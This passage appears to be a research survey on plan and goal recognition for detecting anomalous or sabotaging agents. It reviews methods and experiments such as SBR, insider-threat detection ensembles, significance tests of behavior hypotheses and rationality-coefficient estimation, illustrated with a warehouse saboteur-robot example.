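Symbolic Behavior Recognition (SBR) is the part of the system that looks for anomalies. Its library is a graph of plan steps, in which some links divide a step into smaller ones and others give the order of steps. Avrahami-Zilberbrand (2009), in *Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition and Detection of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, illustrates this with a library for soccer-playing robots. Its top-level plans are defending, attacking and scoring, and defending includes turning, with or without the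 ball. Each step has conditions that the observer can check. For a kick at the goal, both the ball and the opponent's goal must be visible, with the ball within a certain distance and the goal within shooting range.

When an observation arrives, SBR timestamps every step whose conditions the observation meets. It then follows the links from each timestamped step up to the top of the library. A complete path, such as defending, then turning, then turning with the ball, is a hypothesis about what the actor is doing.

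SBR next checks each path against the earlier observations. The actor may have stayed in the same step, moved to the next one, or abandoned its plan and started another from the beginning. If none of these could have led to the current step, SBR drops the path. Steps can also have a minimum and maximum duration. A passenger standing still may look normal at every instant, but if the library allows a one-minute pause and the passenger stands still for an hour, SBR drops that path too. If no paths remain, SBR reports an anomaly.

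SBR is fast because it doesn't rank the surviving paths. In the worst case, the work for each observation grows with the number of matching steps times the depth of the library. Extensions to SBR handle missing observations and actors that interrupt a plan and return to it later. This flexibility makes the recognizer more realistic but also lets more behavior pass as normal. For example, because an actor may abandon a plan at any time, a series of abandoned plans can pass even if the series as a whole makes no sense.

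SBR doesn't use probabilities, so behavior is either in its library or not, and someone has to decide where normal behavior ends. In the warehouse, an average of one in ten moves by robots bound for A, B or C is to the west, but any number of westward moves is possible. If the library allowed everything possible, SBR would never report an anomaly. Suppose instead that the library limits westward moves and the observer watches ten moves.

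| Westward moves allowed | Honest robots flagged | Saboteurs bound for D flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 62% |

With a limit of three, the observer catches most saboteurs bound for D without having D on any list. But a robot heading for an unlisted corner in the northeast never breaks this rule, because it never goes west. A model of normal behavior detects only departures in the features it describes.

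### Experiments with walking paths

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested SBR on data from CAVIAR, a European research project that recorded surveillance videos and labeled people's positions by hand. They converted the positions to points on the floor and added random errors with a standard deviation of 11 centimeters to imitate a real camera tracker.

A learning program built the library by dividing the floor into squares and recording the sequence of squares along each training path. People rarely walk exactly the same line twice, so the program lets each square extend a little into its neighbors. The size of this overlap is the library's relaxation, and a larger relaxation lets more paths match.

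The training data were 100 noisy copies of a single curved path. The test data were 300 simulated trajectories, 100 each of that path, a path that curves differently toward the end, and a path that turns back. The squares were 55 centimeters wide. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of abnormal trajectories that set off an alarm, were both perfect at relaxations of 11 to 15 centimeters. SBR also flagged some normal trajectories at relaxations below 11 centimeters and began to miss abnormal ones above 15.

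These scores don't measure when the alarm came. Up to a relaxation of about 12 centimeters, the average alarm on the differently curved path came before the walker had left the normal route. Such an alarm still counted as correct because the walker later did something abnormal, but it was not a response to that behavior. Timing was best at a relaxation of 16 centimeters, just outside the range with perfect precision and recall. At that setting, SBR flagged 1 percent of these walkers too early and 1 percent too late. In a separate test on U-turns, with the relaxation at 15 centimeters, SBR needed about 2.5 seconds after the turn to catch all of them.

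Other tests used tracks from a commercial camera system, supplied by AVNET, an Israeli consortium that developed technology for detecting suspicious activity. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka divided 164 normal trajectories into ten groups and tested SBR on each group after training it on the other nine. The mean false-positive rate was 2.375 percent, or four false alarms in all.

The tests of abnormal behavior were much smaller. In one, SBR learned from 18 trajectories and flagged one person who made a U-turn. In another, it learned from 151 trajectories and flagged one person who stood still for a long time. A detector that missed half of all U-turns would have an even chance of passing a test with only one. These results therefore show that SBR can detect such behavior, but not how often it does.

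They provide even less evidence about a deliberate adversary. None of the abnormal trajectories came from someone trying to pass as normal, and a U-turn is easy to spot when everyone else walks straight on. A thief who took the usual route to the usual place and stole something there would match the library of paths at every step.

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka limit their work to keyhole recognition. They point out that if the actor knows it is being observed, the observer has to consider that any normal behavior may be staged, which makes it hard to rule anything out.

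### What the library of normal behavior has to contain

Both approaches depend on a complete library. An observer with a library of threats misses the threats it leaves out. Using a library of normal behavior means the observer no longer has to list every goal a saboteur might have, but it now has to know everything an honest actor might do. Otherwise it raises false alarms, for instance when an honest robot is the first to use a new corridor.

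This is usually an easier problem, because honest behavior is common and the observer can collect examples of it. But if the saboteur was already at work when the observer collected them, the library includes its routes too. Young, Memory and colleagues make a similar point in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* about employees who turn to malicious activity so gradually that it looks normal against their own records.

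Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also caution that no measure of how badly behavior fails to match a library is universally accepted. A closer match gives an observer more reason for concern when it is looking for known threats, but a worse match should when it is looking for anomalies. SBR returns the same empty set for a walker who strays slightly off the path and for one who climbs over a counter.

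An observer can use several libraries to create levels of anomaly. The four limits in the warehouse table would work this way. A robot that makes two westward moves breaks only the strictest limit, while one that makes five breaks all four. This gives the observer a rough scale, but it depends on which limits someone chose and which features they apply to.

### Combining many weak signs

Saboteurs may never do anything conspicuous enough to cross a sensible threshold for suspicion. In *Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions*, Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe (2012) consider an airport passenger who tends to turn away from security officers, but never so obviously that a single encounter would justify suspicion.

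Their system estimates how suspicious each encounter between a passenger and an officer is, then combines the estimates. They require that a suspicious encounter never lower a passenger's overall score and that a normal one never raise it. Their own method, F-UPR, also gives more weight to suspicious behavior when it recurs. In their example, a full U-turn in front of an officer scores 1 and a half-turn by itself scores 0.5. If a passenger makes the half-turn after the full U-turn, the half-turn also scores 1, for a total of 2 instead of 1.5. Normal encounters reduce the score, but more slowly for passengers with more past suspicious encounters.

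They tested the system in a simulated airport with 100 agents, including 5 to 25 officers and one suspicious passenger who tried to avoid them. They ran 30 simulations for each number of officers, with an average of 215 encounters per run, then resampled the data so that suspicious cases made up 20 percent. The table gives the results with ten officers. The first two columns of figures use the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall. The last column uses a threshold low enough to catch every suspicious passenger.

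| Method | Recall | Precision | Normal passengers flagged when all suspicious ones are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting suspicious encounters | 62% | 46% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes, which treats encounters as independent | 86% | 58% | 27% |
| Hidden Markov models, which allow intentions to change | 60% | 71% | 53% |
| UPR, which adds up costs without regard to history | 86% | 72% | 26% |
| F-UPR | 91% | 91% | 22% |

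How an observer combines weak signs makes a large difference. The last column looks worse at the simulation's original ratio of normal to suspicious passengers, where flagging 22 percent of the normal ones would mean about 19 false alarms for every suspicious one.

F-UPR and UPR also did better with more observations. Kaluža and colleagues simulated 100 dangerous drivers who zigzagged between lanes and 1,000 safe ones. F-UPR's F-measure, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.63 after 25 observations, 0.90 after 75 and 1.00 after 125. UPR's was 0.54, 0.80 and 0.95 at the same points.

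The airport system doesn't need to know what a passenger is planning, but it learned to judge encounters from examples of both ordinary and suspicious passengers, so it isn't a model of normal behavior alone. The simulated suspicious passengers behaved the way security officials expected nervous people to. Kaluža and colleagues concede that a highly trained person might act normally around officers. A saboteur that feels no stress, such as a warehouse robot, would have no reason to avoid officers unless it expected them to interfere.

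### A ferry bound for the wrong dock

Knowing an actor's normal destinations can reveal an anomaly that its movements alone do not. In *Maritime Threat Detection using Plan Recognition*, Auslander, Gupta and Aha simulated traffic on the Potomac River near Washington. In one scenario, a ferry that normally travels between National Harbor and a fictitious airport dock goes from the dock to Old Town instead. The case resembles an unlisted goal because Old Town is on the map but isn't one of the ferry's routine destinations.

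The study compared two plan recognizers with a behavior recognizer. One plan recognizer used a planner to compute the route, speed and activities expected for each routine goal. The other retrieved hand-written examples of routes. Both dropped a plan when the ferry's speed, track or bearing no longer fitted it, allowed for maneuvers such as avoiding a collision, and reported an anomaly if no plan remained. The behavior recognizer used weighted rules for factors such as speed and distance from docks, but had no information about the ferry's intended route.

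Auslander and colleagues ran each scenario ten times and had the recognizers label each vessel's activity at every time step. For the ferry to Old Town, the planner-based recognizer labeled the anomaly correctly 93 percent of the time and took an average of 118 seconds to detect it. The example-based recognizer was correct 98 percent of the time and took an average of 27 seconds. The behavior recognizer never detected the anomaly, because a ferry cruising to the wrong dock moves like any other ferry.

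The behavior recognizer did better when one of two motorboats on a collision course deliberately ignored the rule to turn aside. It labeled the anomaly correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the planner-based recognizer and 91 percent for the example-based one, although these differences were not statistically significant. It detected the violation in 10.7 seconds on average, while the plan recognizers took 90.4 and 64.7 seconds, respectively. Auslander and colleagues suggest combining behavior and plan recognition, since either a saboteur's destination or its immediate conduct might give it away.

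The conditions favored the plan recognizers. The planner-based recognizer used the same planning model that controlled the simulated vessels, so its model of normal behavior was largely correct by design. No scenario had more than four vessels. A busy river where crews have undocumented habits would be a harder test of whether the library is complete.

### Unknown threats among real employees

Young and colleagues tested detectors on records of the real behavior of 5,500 computer users at a large corporation. The records held about 1,000 events per user per active day, including logins, emails, file operations and website visits. An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, added invented malicious activity to real users' records. Over eight months, it inserted 27 instances of 13 scenarios, which the detectors' developers had not seen.

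The detectors scored each user-day (one person's activity on one day) by how unusual it was compared with that person's past or with other users. No single detector was best every month, so Young and colleagues combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble identifies the user-days that the detectors rate as most unusual, then averages the scores of detectors that match this consensus but differ from one another. It uses no labeled examples of threats.

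They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious user-day ranks above a randomly chosen non-malicious one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The ensemble's monthly AUC was between 0.72 and 0.90. The best single detector each month, which they could identify only afterward, scored between 0.75 and 0.98.

The team had also built detectors for specific threats they imagined, such as a saboteur who destroys data or a thief who steals intellectual property. The ensemble generally performed better than these detectors, even when an imagined threat resembled what the red team had inserted. The ensemble excluded all of them from its final average, and disabling them altogether had little effect on its AUC. The evidence that an observer can detect a plan without a description of it is much stronger here than in the experiments with walking paths.

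In October 2012, the red team inserted two groups of three conspirators who communicated little with each other. The inserted events made up only 0.5 to 0.6 percent of each conspirator's activity that month. The most successful detector ranked a malicious user-day from one group 17th and one from the other 13th out of about 150,000. An investigator working down its list would soon have found someone from each group, but could not have known in advance which detector would work best.

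The ensemble's AUC that month was 0.89, so on average about 17,000 other user-days ranked above a malicious one. An observer may need only one good lead to uncover a conspiracy, and the AUC doesn't measure how easy that lead would be to find.

In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the experiment to 16 months and 54 instances of 28 scenarios. The ensemble's AUC was still generally within about 5 percent of the best detector's. One detector reached an AUC of 0.97 in May 2013, but over the whole period it averaged 85 percent of the ensemble's AUC.

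Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the true precision, recall or false-alarm rate, because nobody knows which of the real employees were innocent, and an employee counted as a false alarm might have been a thief. The red team also worked without detailed knowledge of the detectors. This kept the developers and the red team from influencing each other's work, but it means the experiment didn't include an insider who planned around the detectors.

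### Disagreement within a team

An observer of a team can also define normal behavior as what the members agreed to do. Two earlier recognizers, RESL and YOYO, do this to detect teamwork failures. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe them as relatives of SBR that use knowledge of the team's structure to find members who are carrying out a plan other than the agreed one. The recognizer tries to explain the members' behavior by the agreed plan. If it cannot, it treats the disagreement as a recognition failure, much as SBR treats an empty set of explanations as an anomaly.

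Suppose three warehouse robots have agreed to take a load to A, but one heads for B. B is a normal destination, so the robot's route matches one in a library of normal routes. The observer can detect the problem only by comparing the robot with its teammates. The observer could detect a robot heading for D in the same way, even if D weren't on its list of candidate goals.

The observer has to know what the members were supposed to agree on. Avrahami-Zilberbrand points out that YOYO requires this information. Her own method tracks groups as they form and split up, and it needs no fixed team structure. But it cannot identify a split as an anomaly without information about what the team intended, because two robots may separate either when one has deserted or when the job requires it.

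RESL and YOYO also ignore earlier observations when inferring what each member is currently doing, and they don't check durations. They would not detect a disagreement if a member always appeared to be on the agreed step but took five times as long as it should. A disagreement they do detect may have arisen because a robot missed the message that the plan had changed.

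## How can a recognizer test whether any listed goal explains what it sees?

Each goal on the warehouse observer's list has a row of move probabilities. The observer can use these rows to compare A with B and C. It can also use A's row alone to work out how robots heading for A usually move and how unusual a particular robot would be among them. If the robot would be very unusual among the robots heading for each of the three goals, the observer has grounds to doubt its list.

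A simple check is to count the moves in any direction except north. A robot heading for A makes three such moves in ten on average. The saboteur, heading for the unlisted corner D, made five in its first ten. A robot heading for A would make five or more with probability 0.15. By then, the posterior probability of A had already reached 0.9999. If the saboteur continues at the same rate, it will have made twenty such moves after forty, and a robot heading for A would make twenty or more with probability of about 0.006.

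In the table, the observer rejects A only if fewer than 1 percent of robots heading for A would go off course so often.

| Moves watched | Off-course moves needed to reject A | Robots bound for A wrongly flagged | Saboteurs bound for D flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.6% | 56% |
| 80 | 35 | 0.6% | 89% |

The observer becomes sure of A long before it has grounds to reject A. The posterior for A rises quickly because B and C predict the saboteur's moves so badly. The count takes longer to build up, since a robot that goes north half the time behaves much like one that goes north 70 percent of the time.

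Counting works here because the move probabilities never change. Most actors' choices depend on where they are and what others have just done, so an observer needs a test that allows for changing probabilities.

### Comparing the actor with samples from the hypothesis

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops a significance test for such actors. The hypothesis, π*, can be any rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and the observer doesn't need an alternative hypothesis to test it.

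After each action, the observer also draws an action from the probabilities that π* gave at that point. This produces a sampled sequence, â, alongside the real one, a. The observer then scores both sequences with several score functions, z₁ to z_K, each of which measures how well a sequence agrees with π*. The test statistic is the average difference between the scores:

T(a, â) = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(a^τ, π*) − z_k(â^τ, π*)]

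Here t is the number of actions so far, a^τ and â^τ are the first τ actions of each sequence, and w_k is the weight of the k-th score function. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mostly used equal weights.

To find out how large a difference chance alone would produce, the observer draws more sequences from π* and compares each of them with â in the same way. If ã stands for such a sequence, the p-value is:

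p = P(|T(ã, â)| ≥ |T(a, â)|)

The observer rejects the hypothesis if p is below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three score functions. The first divides the probability of the chosen action by the probability of the most likely action and averages the result over time. The second measures how close the probability of the chosen action is to that of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The third measures the overlap between how often the actor took each action and how often the hypothesis predicted it.

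When the hypothesis is A, the first two scores depend only on how often the robot goes north. On the first score, a move north earns 1 and any other move earns 1/7, so the saboteur averages 0.57 while robots heading for A average 0.74. The third score also depends on where the robot goes when it isn't going north. The saboteur's ten moves overlap with A's row by 0.5 for north and 0.1 for west, a total of 0.6. Only about 2 percent of robots heading for A would score that low after ten moves, although 15 percent would go off course as often. The choice of score function can therefore matter as much as the number of observations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine several scores because they don't know of one that only the correct hypothesis always maximizes.

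### Learning the distribution of the test statistic

If the hypothesis is correct, T eventually follows a normal distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove this with a version of the central limit theorem that doesn't require every step to have the same distribution. But early on, T can be heavily skewed in either direction, so a normal curve may fit badly when a warning would be most useful.

They therefore fit a skew-normal distribution, which has parameters for location, scale and asymmetry. When the asymmetry parameter is zero, the distribution is normal, so the same formula works early and late. The observer estimates the parameters from the sampled sequences and updates them less often as evidence accumulates. In one example with ten possible actions, the fitted curve was close to the true distribution after ten steps.

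The algorithm returns an approximate p-value. Calculating the tail area of a skew-normal distribution is cumbersome, so the algorithm instead divides the height of the fitted curve at the observed T by its height at the peak. For a normal curve, this ratio drops below 0.01 at about three standard deviations from the center, and only about 0.24 percent of the distribution lies farther out. A nominal 1 percent level is therefore stricter than it appears once T has become normal.

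### How accurate the test was

The first experiments used agents whose action probabilities were random at every step and did not depend on other agents' actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, with 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. The observer's hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions and was another randomly generated behavior in the rest. They measured accuracy as the percentage of steps at which the test made the right decision, using a significance level of 0.01.

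Accuracy was often close to 100 percent and did not generally fall as the number of actions grew. The exceptions involved the third score function, which rarely identified wrong hypotheses when used alone, because the average frequencies of any two random behaviors become the same over time. Combining it with the second score helped, but the test was slow to reject wrong hypotheses when there were many possible actions. The third score is the least informative of the three here but the most informative in the warehouse, which is another reason to use several scores.

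The test also required little computation. Fifty sampled sequences were enough even with 20 actions, and ten sequences still gave an average accuracy of 90 percent. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds, including the curve fitting.

These figures give little indication of how soon the test rejects a wrong hypothesis. If it takes 100 steps to reject one and rejects it at every step after that, its accuracy over 10,000 steps is still 99 percent. A warehouse saboteur might reach its corner in far fewer than 100 steps. The wrong hypotheses were also random, whereas an observer of a saboteur has to reject even the listed goal that best fits the saboteur's behavior.

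### The weakness of a test that only watches

The results were less consistent when the agents adapted to each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 simple two-player games and three kinds of agent: decision trees, neural networks, and agents that lead, follow or punish their partner. For each kind, they ran ten interactions of 10,000 steps in every game. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, whichever scores they used.

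The cause was a lack of relevant evidence. An agent following a decision tree might cooperate until its partner betrays it, then behave differently. If the observer never betrays the agent, it sees only one branch of the tree, and a hypothesis that is wrong only about the other branch predicts every move correctly. In the warehouse, a saboteur might head for A whenever a supervisor is present and for D otherwise. An observer that collects data only while the supervisor is there will not reject A, no matter how many moves it records.

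When the observer acted randomly, it saw more of the other agent's behavior and accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. Accuracy remained relatively low for neural networks, possibly because random actions did not draw out the relevant differences. Some networks also differed only by tiny probabilities, which would take much more evidence to detect.

The test also rejects a complete pattern of behavior, which is more specific than a goal. A robot that never strays on its way to A would eventually fail the test of A's row, because the row predicts that 30 percent of its moves will be off course. The observer would then be right to reject the row even though the robot is going to A.

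### Estimating β together with the goal

One way to separate the goal from how closely the actor follows it is to treat β, the inverse temperature, as unknown. The usual choice model is:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; g))

Here Q(x, u; g) is the value of taking action u in situation x for an actor with goal g, and the sum runs over all available actions u′. Instead of fixing β, the observer considers several values and keeps a belief b(β, g) in every combination of a value and a goal. After each action, it updates them all:

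b′(β, g) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β, g) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g′) b(β′, g′)

The sum now runs over all combinations of β′ and g′. A goal with a high β explains the behavior well. If the actor looks almost random (low β) whichever goal the observer assumes, the candidate set is probably inadequate.

In the warehouse, a move toward the goal is worth one point and any other move is worth nothing, so the probability of a move toward the goal is e^β / (e^β + 3). Robots that go north 70 percent of the time have a fitted β of ln 7, or 1.95, for A. The saboteur goes north half the time, so its fitted β for A is ln 3, or 1.10. It never goes east or south, so its fitted β for B and C is zero, the lowest value the model allows.

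Letting β vary makes the observer less certain at first. Suppose it considers β values of 0, 1.10 and 1.95, and starts by treating all nine combinations of β and goal as equally likely. After the saboteur's ten moves, the probability of A is 0.77 instead of 0.9999. But after forty moves it is 0.994, nearly all of it from the combination of A and β = 1.10. The observer has concluded that the robot is heading for A, but rather carelessly. To avoid this mistake, it must treat a low β as a sign that the list may be missing the true goal, and it must decide what counts as low.

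An observer that flags a robot when its most likely β is below 1.5 for every listed goal flags 83 percent of saboteurs after ten moves, but also 35 percent of honest robots heading for A. After forty moves, it flags 92 percent of saboteurs and 12 percent of those honest robots.

### Pedestrians with an unknown destination

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used β to help a small drone avoid people walking nearby. They interpret β, often called the rationality coefficient, as the drone's confidence in its model of the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about gets a low β even though they are behaving sensibly. When β falls, the drone predicts a wider range of movements and gives the person more room.

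Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. In the first, the destination was on the drone's list and nothing was in the way. In the second, people had to avoid a spill that the drone's model did not include. In the third, they walked to two listed destinations and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The researchers replayed the walks to a simulated drone and compared the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

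The drone performed similarly with the adaptive β and both fixed ones when the model was complete. With the spill, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance from the walker and reached its destination sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the walker. With the unlisted destination, which is the setting closest to the problem of an unlisted goal, all three versions kept about the same minimum distance, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Fisac and colleagues measured distance and travel time, so their results don't show how often a low β correctly indicated that a destination was missing.

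The method also discounts old observations, because a person's behavior may change. This helps when an actor follows a listed goal for a long time and then switches to an unlisted one, but it limits how much weak evidence the observer can accumulate. A warehouse observer that effectively used only the last ten moves would never reduce its false-alarm rate below 35 percent, however long it watched.

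The joint update is no longer slow. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) draws many combinations of β and destination from the current belief and simulates the resulting walks in parallel on a graphics processor. The system makes predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor, and can handle several people at once. It forecasts where people will go but has no step for rejecting the whole list of destinations.

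### Teaching a robot arm something it cannot represent

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the same idea to a robot that learns what people want from how they move its arm. The hypotheses here are objectives instead of destinations. Each objective, θ, gives different weights to three features of a movement: its efficiency, the distance between the cup and the table, and how far the cup stays from a laptop. If Φ(x) contains the feature values of a movement x, the choice model and the joint update become:

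P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β)

The robot considered 19 objectives and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. It compared a demonstration with 1,500 sampled movements because it could not compare it with every possible one. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification if the most likely β is below a threshold for every objective.

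No single threshold works for every problem, because doubling every weight in θ and halving β gives the same predictions. The robot therefore has to keep all the objectives on the same scale. In the warehouse, for example, if a move toward the goal earned two points instead of one, every fitted β would be half as large even though the robots behaved the same way.

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. In the first of four case studies, they kept the cup away from a laptop, an objective on the robot's list. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct objective. In the second, they kept the cup away from their bodies, an objective the robot could not represent. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the objectives, at the lowest values of β. Combining all twelve demonstrations strengthened this result.

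The other two case studies were less clear. When people started from a different position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot was highly confident that they were trying to avoid the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an objective on the list, most lowered it gradually, but the best movement by the robot's definition would have lowered it immediately. No single objective stood out after one demonstration, but the correct one did once the robot had combined all twelve.

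An unlisted objective can therefore produce a high β, indicating a good fit, if it resembles a listed one. A listed objective can produce a poor fit if the robot defines it differently than the demonstrators do. More data helped in both cases, because only some of the movements away from people's bodies also avoided the laptop.

### Judging a single push

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. The full joint update was too slow for this, so Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, introduced a faster estimate. The robot calculates how a push changed the features it knows about, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. In the later version, the estimate is:

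β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can be pushed, and λ is the weight given to human effort. If someone pushes the arm straight down toward the table, u and u* are nearly equal and β̂ is high. If someone pushes it mostly sideways and also lowers it a little, β̂ is low because a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so the person probably wanted something other than to lower the arm.

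In tests with another twelve people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). It was near zero for pushes about a feature the robot didn't know, and varied widely for the other pushes because some people were better at correcting the arm than others. The researchers used these labeled examples to convert β̂ into a probability that the robot understood a push. An observer watching for saboteurs could collect similar examples of honest behavior, but would have few examples of sabotage.

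Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study in which twelve people each performed four tasks, correcting the height of a cup above the table in two and its angle in the other two. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. One version of the robot learned from every push as if the model could explain it, and the other learned less when β̂ was low.

The researchers measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's final movement and those of the desired movement. When the feature was unknown, estimating β didn't teach the robot the right objective, but it significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). When the feature was known, estimating β made no significant difference (p = 0.9991). The robot's feature weights also shifted back and forth less with the estimated β when the feature was unknown (p = 0.0025). In a survey, participants reported less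 unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

### Testing the whole candidate set

An observer has to reject every goal on its list before it can conclude that the true goal is missing. It can test each goal at the same significance level however long the list is. If the true goal is listed, the observer can reject the whole list only by rejecting that goal, and a test at the 1 percent level rejects the true goal at most 1 percent of the time.

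In the warehouse, B and C are easy to reject. A robot heading for B has about a 6 in a million chance of making ten moves in a row without going east. The outcome therefore depends on A, the listed goal that best fits the saboteur's behavior. Adding goals to the list makes an unlisted one harder to detect, because the saboteur's moves might happen to fit one of the new goals.

Albrecht and colleagues describe another option, testing the listed types as a single combined hypothesis. This hypothesis predicts each action by averaging the types' predictions, weighted by the observer's current beliefs. This tests the predictions the observer actually uses to make decisions. But rejecting the combined hypothesis doesn't prove that the true type is missing, because the observer's beliefs about the listed types may be wrong instead.

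### Looking at the data more than once

The 1 percent level applies to a test that the observer runs once, at a time fixed in advance. An observer watching for sabotage will want to repeat the test, which gives an honest robot more chances to fail. If the observer checks after 10, 20, 40 and 80 moves with the limits in the first table, the total false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.9 percent. To keep the total to 1 percent, the observer could test at a level of 0.25 percent each time. If it checked after every move indefinitely without correcting for the repeated tests, it would eventually reject A for almost every robot heading there.

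Albrecht and Ramamoorthy test at every step and report accuracy as the share of steps with a correct decision. A test that wrongly rejected a true hypothesis at 100 of 10,000 steps would still be 99 percent accurate by this measure, but an observer that stopped a robot at the first rejection would stop it by mistake.

Always-valid tests solve this problem by limiting the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. One such test reuses the learning catch-all, which adapts to the robot's moves. The observer divides the probability of the moves under the catch-all by their probability under A. If the robot is heading for A, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the observer watches. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent. The observer can check after every move and stop at any time, as long as it chose the catch-all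 beforehand.

For a saboteur that alternates between north and west, the ratio passes 100 against B and C on the fifth move and against A on the sixteenth. By the twentieth move, it is at least 189 against every listed goal, whatever β the observer assumes. The test can rule out even the possibility that the saboteur is a careless robot heading for A, because such a robot would stray in all three wrong directions, while the saboteur strays only west. Counting off-course moves could not rule this out, because a robot heading for A with a β of 1.10 also goes off course half the time.

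### When an unlisted objective passes for slight noise

A listed objective can explain behavior fairly well even when the true objective is missing, and the robot then mistakes the difference for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. The problem is worse when the robot can represent many objectives, because one of them may always fit. They conclude that the robot needs many varied demonstrations, so that no wrong objective can explain them all.

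Suppose an unlisted goal lies just west of A in the warehouse, and a robot heading for it moves north 65 percent of the time, west 15 percent, and east and south 10 percent each. Its fitted β for A is 1.72, not far below the 1.95 of a robot that is really heading for A. Even an observer that knew these probabilities would need about 360 moves on average to favor the unlisted goal over A by 100 to 1, and one that had to learn them would need more.

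Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from an incorrect model of how people choose. The formula for β assumes that people make small mistakes more often than large ones and that their mistakes follow no other pattern. Someone with a listed goal and an unusual habit could break that assumption and produce a low β for every goal.

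## How can unexplained behavior be told apart as error, harmless novelty or sabotage?

The residual is the part of a robot's behavior that the best listed goal fails to explain. Goal A explains the warehouse robot's five moves north but not its five moves west. A saboteur heading for the unlisted corner D would leave this residual, but so might a robot with a bad wheel or one that a supervisor had sent to D for spare batteries.

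### Five causes of a residual

| Cause | What happened in the warehouse | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The robot never went west, but a camera misread its position | Another sensor disagrees, or other robots also seem to drift near the same camera |
| Clumsy execution | The robot went west by mistake on its way to A | It steers back toward A, and it errs about as often on other jobs |
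| Unknown plan for a listed goal | The robot took an unfamiliar western corridor to A | It arrives at A, perhaps sooner than by the usual route |
| Harmless unlisted goal | The robot went to D for spare batteries | It reaches D, and the team works as well as before or better |
| Sabotage | The robot went to D to cut the power | It reaches D, and the team's work suffers |

Masters and Vered found that researchers use "noise" both for observations of things that never happened and for wasteful behavior that did happen. The observer should distinguish the two early, because a second sensor can often show whether the behavior happened.

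Sensor errors also tend to have no consistent direction. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) uses this property to check systems that match images, voices or texts against a gallery of known identities. Such a system may reject a blurred photograph of a known person as a stranger. The blurred photograph fits a wide range of possible identities, while a clear photograph of a real stranger fits only a narrow range, so the method treats the rejection of the blurred photograph as less reliable. Similarly, a jittery camera would scatter the robot's apparent moves, but a camera mounted at a slight angle could shift them all to the west.

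To recognize clumsiness, the observer needs to know how well the robot can perform. If it has made 200 nearly perfect trips to A, clumsiness is an unlikely explanation for five wrong moves in ten. An unknown plan is harder to rule out early, because the best evidence for it is that the robot eventually arrives at A. The last two causes may produce the same moves and differ only in what the robot does at D.

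### Charging for unexplained observations

Some recognizers tolerate a residual without looking for its cause. Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, in *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited*, let the planner ignore an observation for a price. They score each plan π by

V(π) = cost(π) + b₁M + b₂N

Here M is the number of observations the plan predicts but the observer did not make, and N is the number of observations the plan leaves unexplained. They set b₁ to 2 and b₂ to 4. To find low-scoring plans with an ordinary planner, they add two artificial actions for each observation. One explains the observation without penalty, but only if the plan has made the observed fact true. The other discards it for a penalty of b₂. The planner must apply one of these actions to every observation, in order.

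The method makes recognition more robust to false observations. Sohrabi and colleagues added two false observations to sequences that averaged about 16. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method then gave the true goal a probability above 5 percent, or ranked it first, in 35 percent of problems. The new method did so in 79 percent with a planner that looks for varied plans, and in 46 percent with one that looks for the thousand best plans but sometimes ran out of time.

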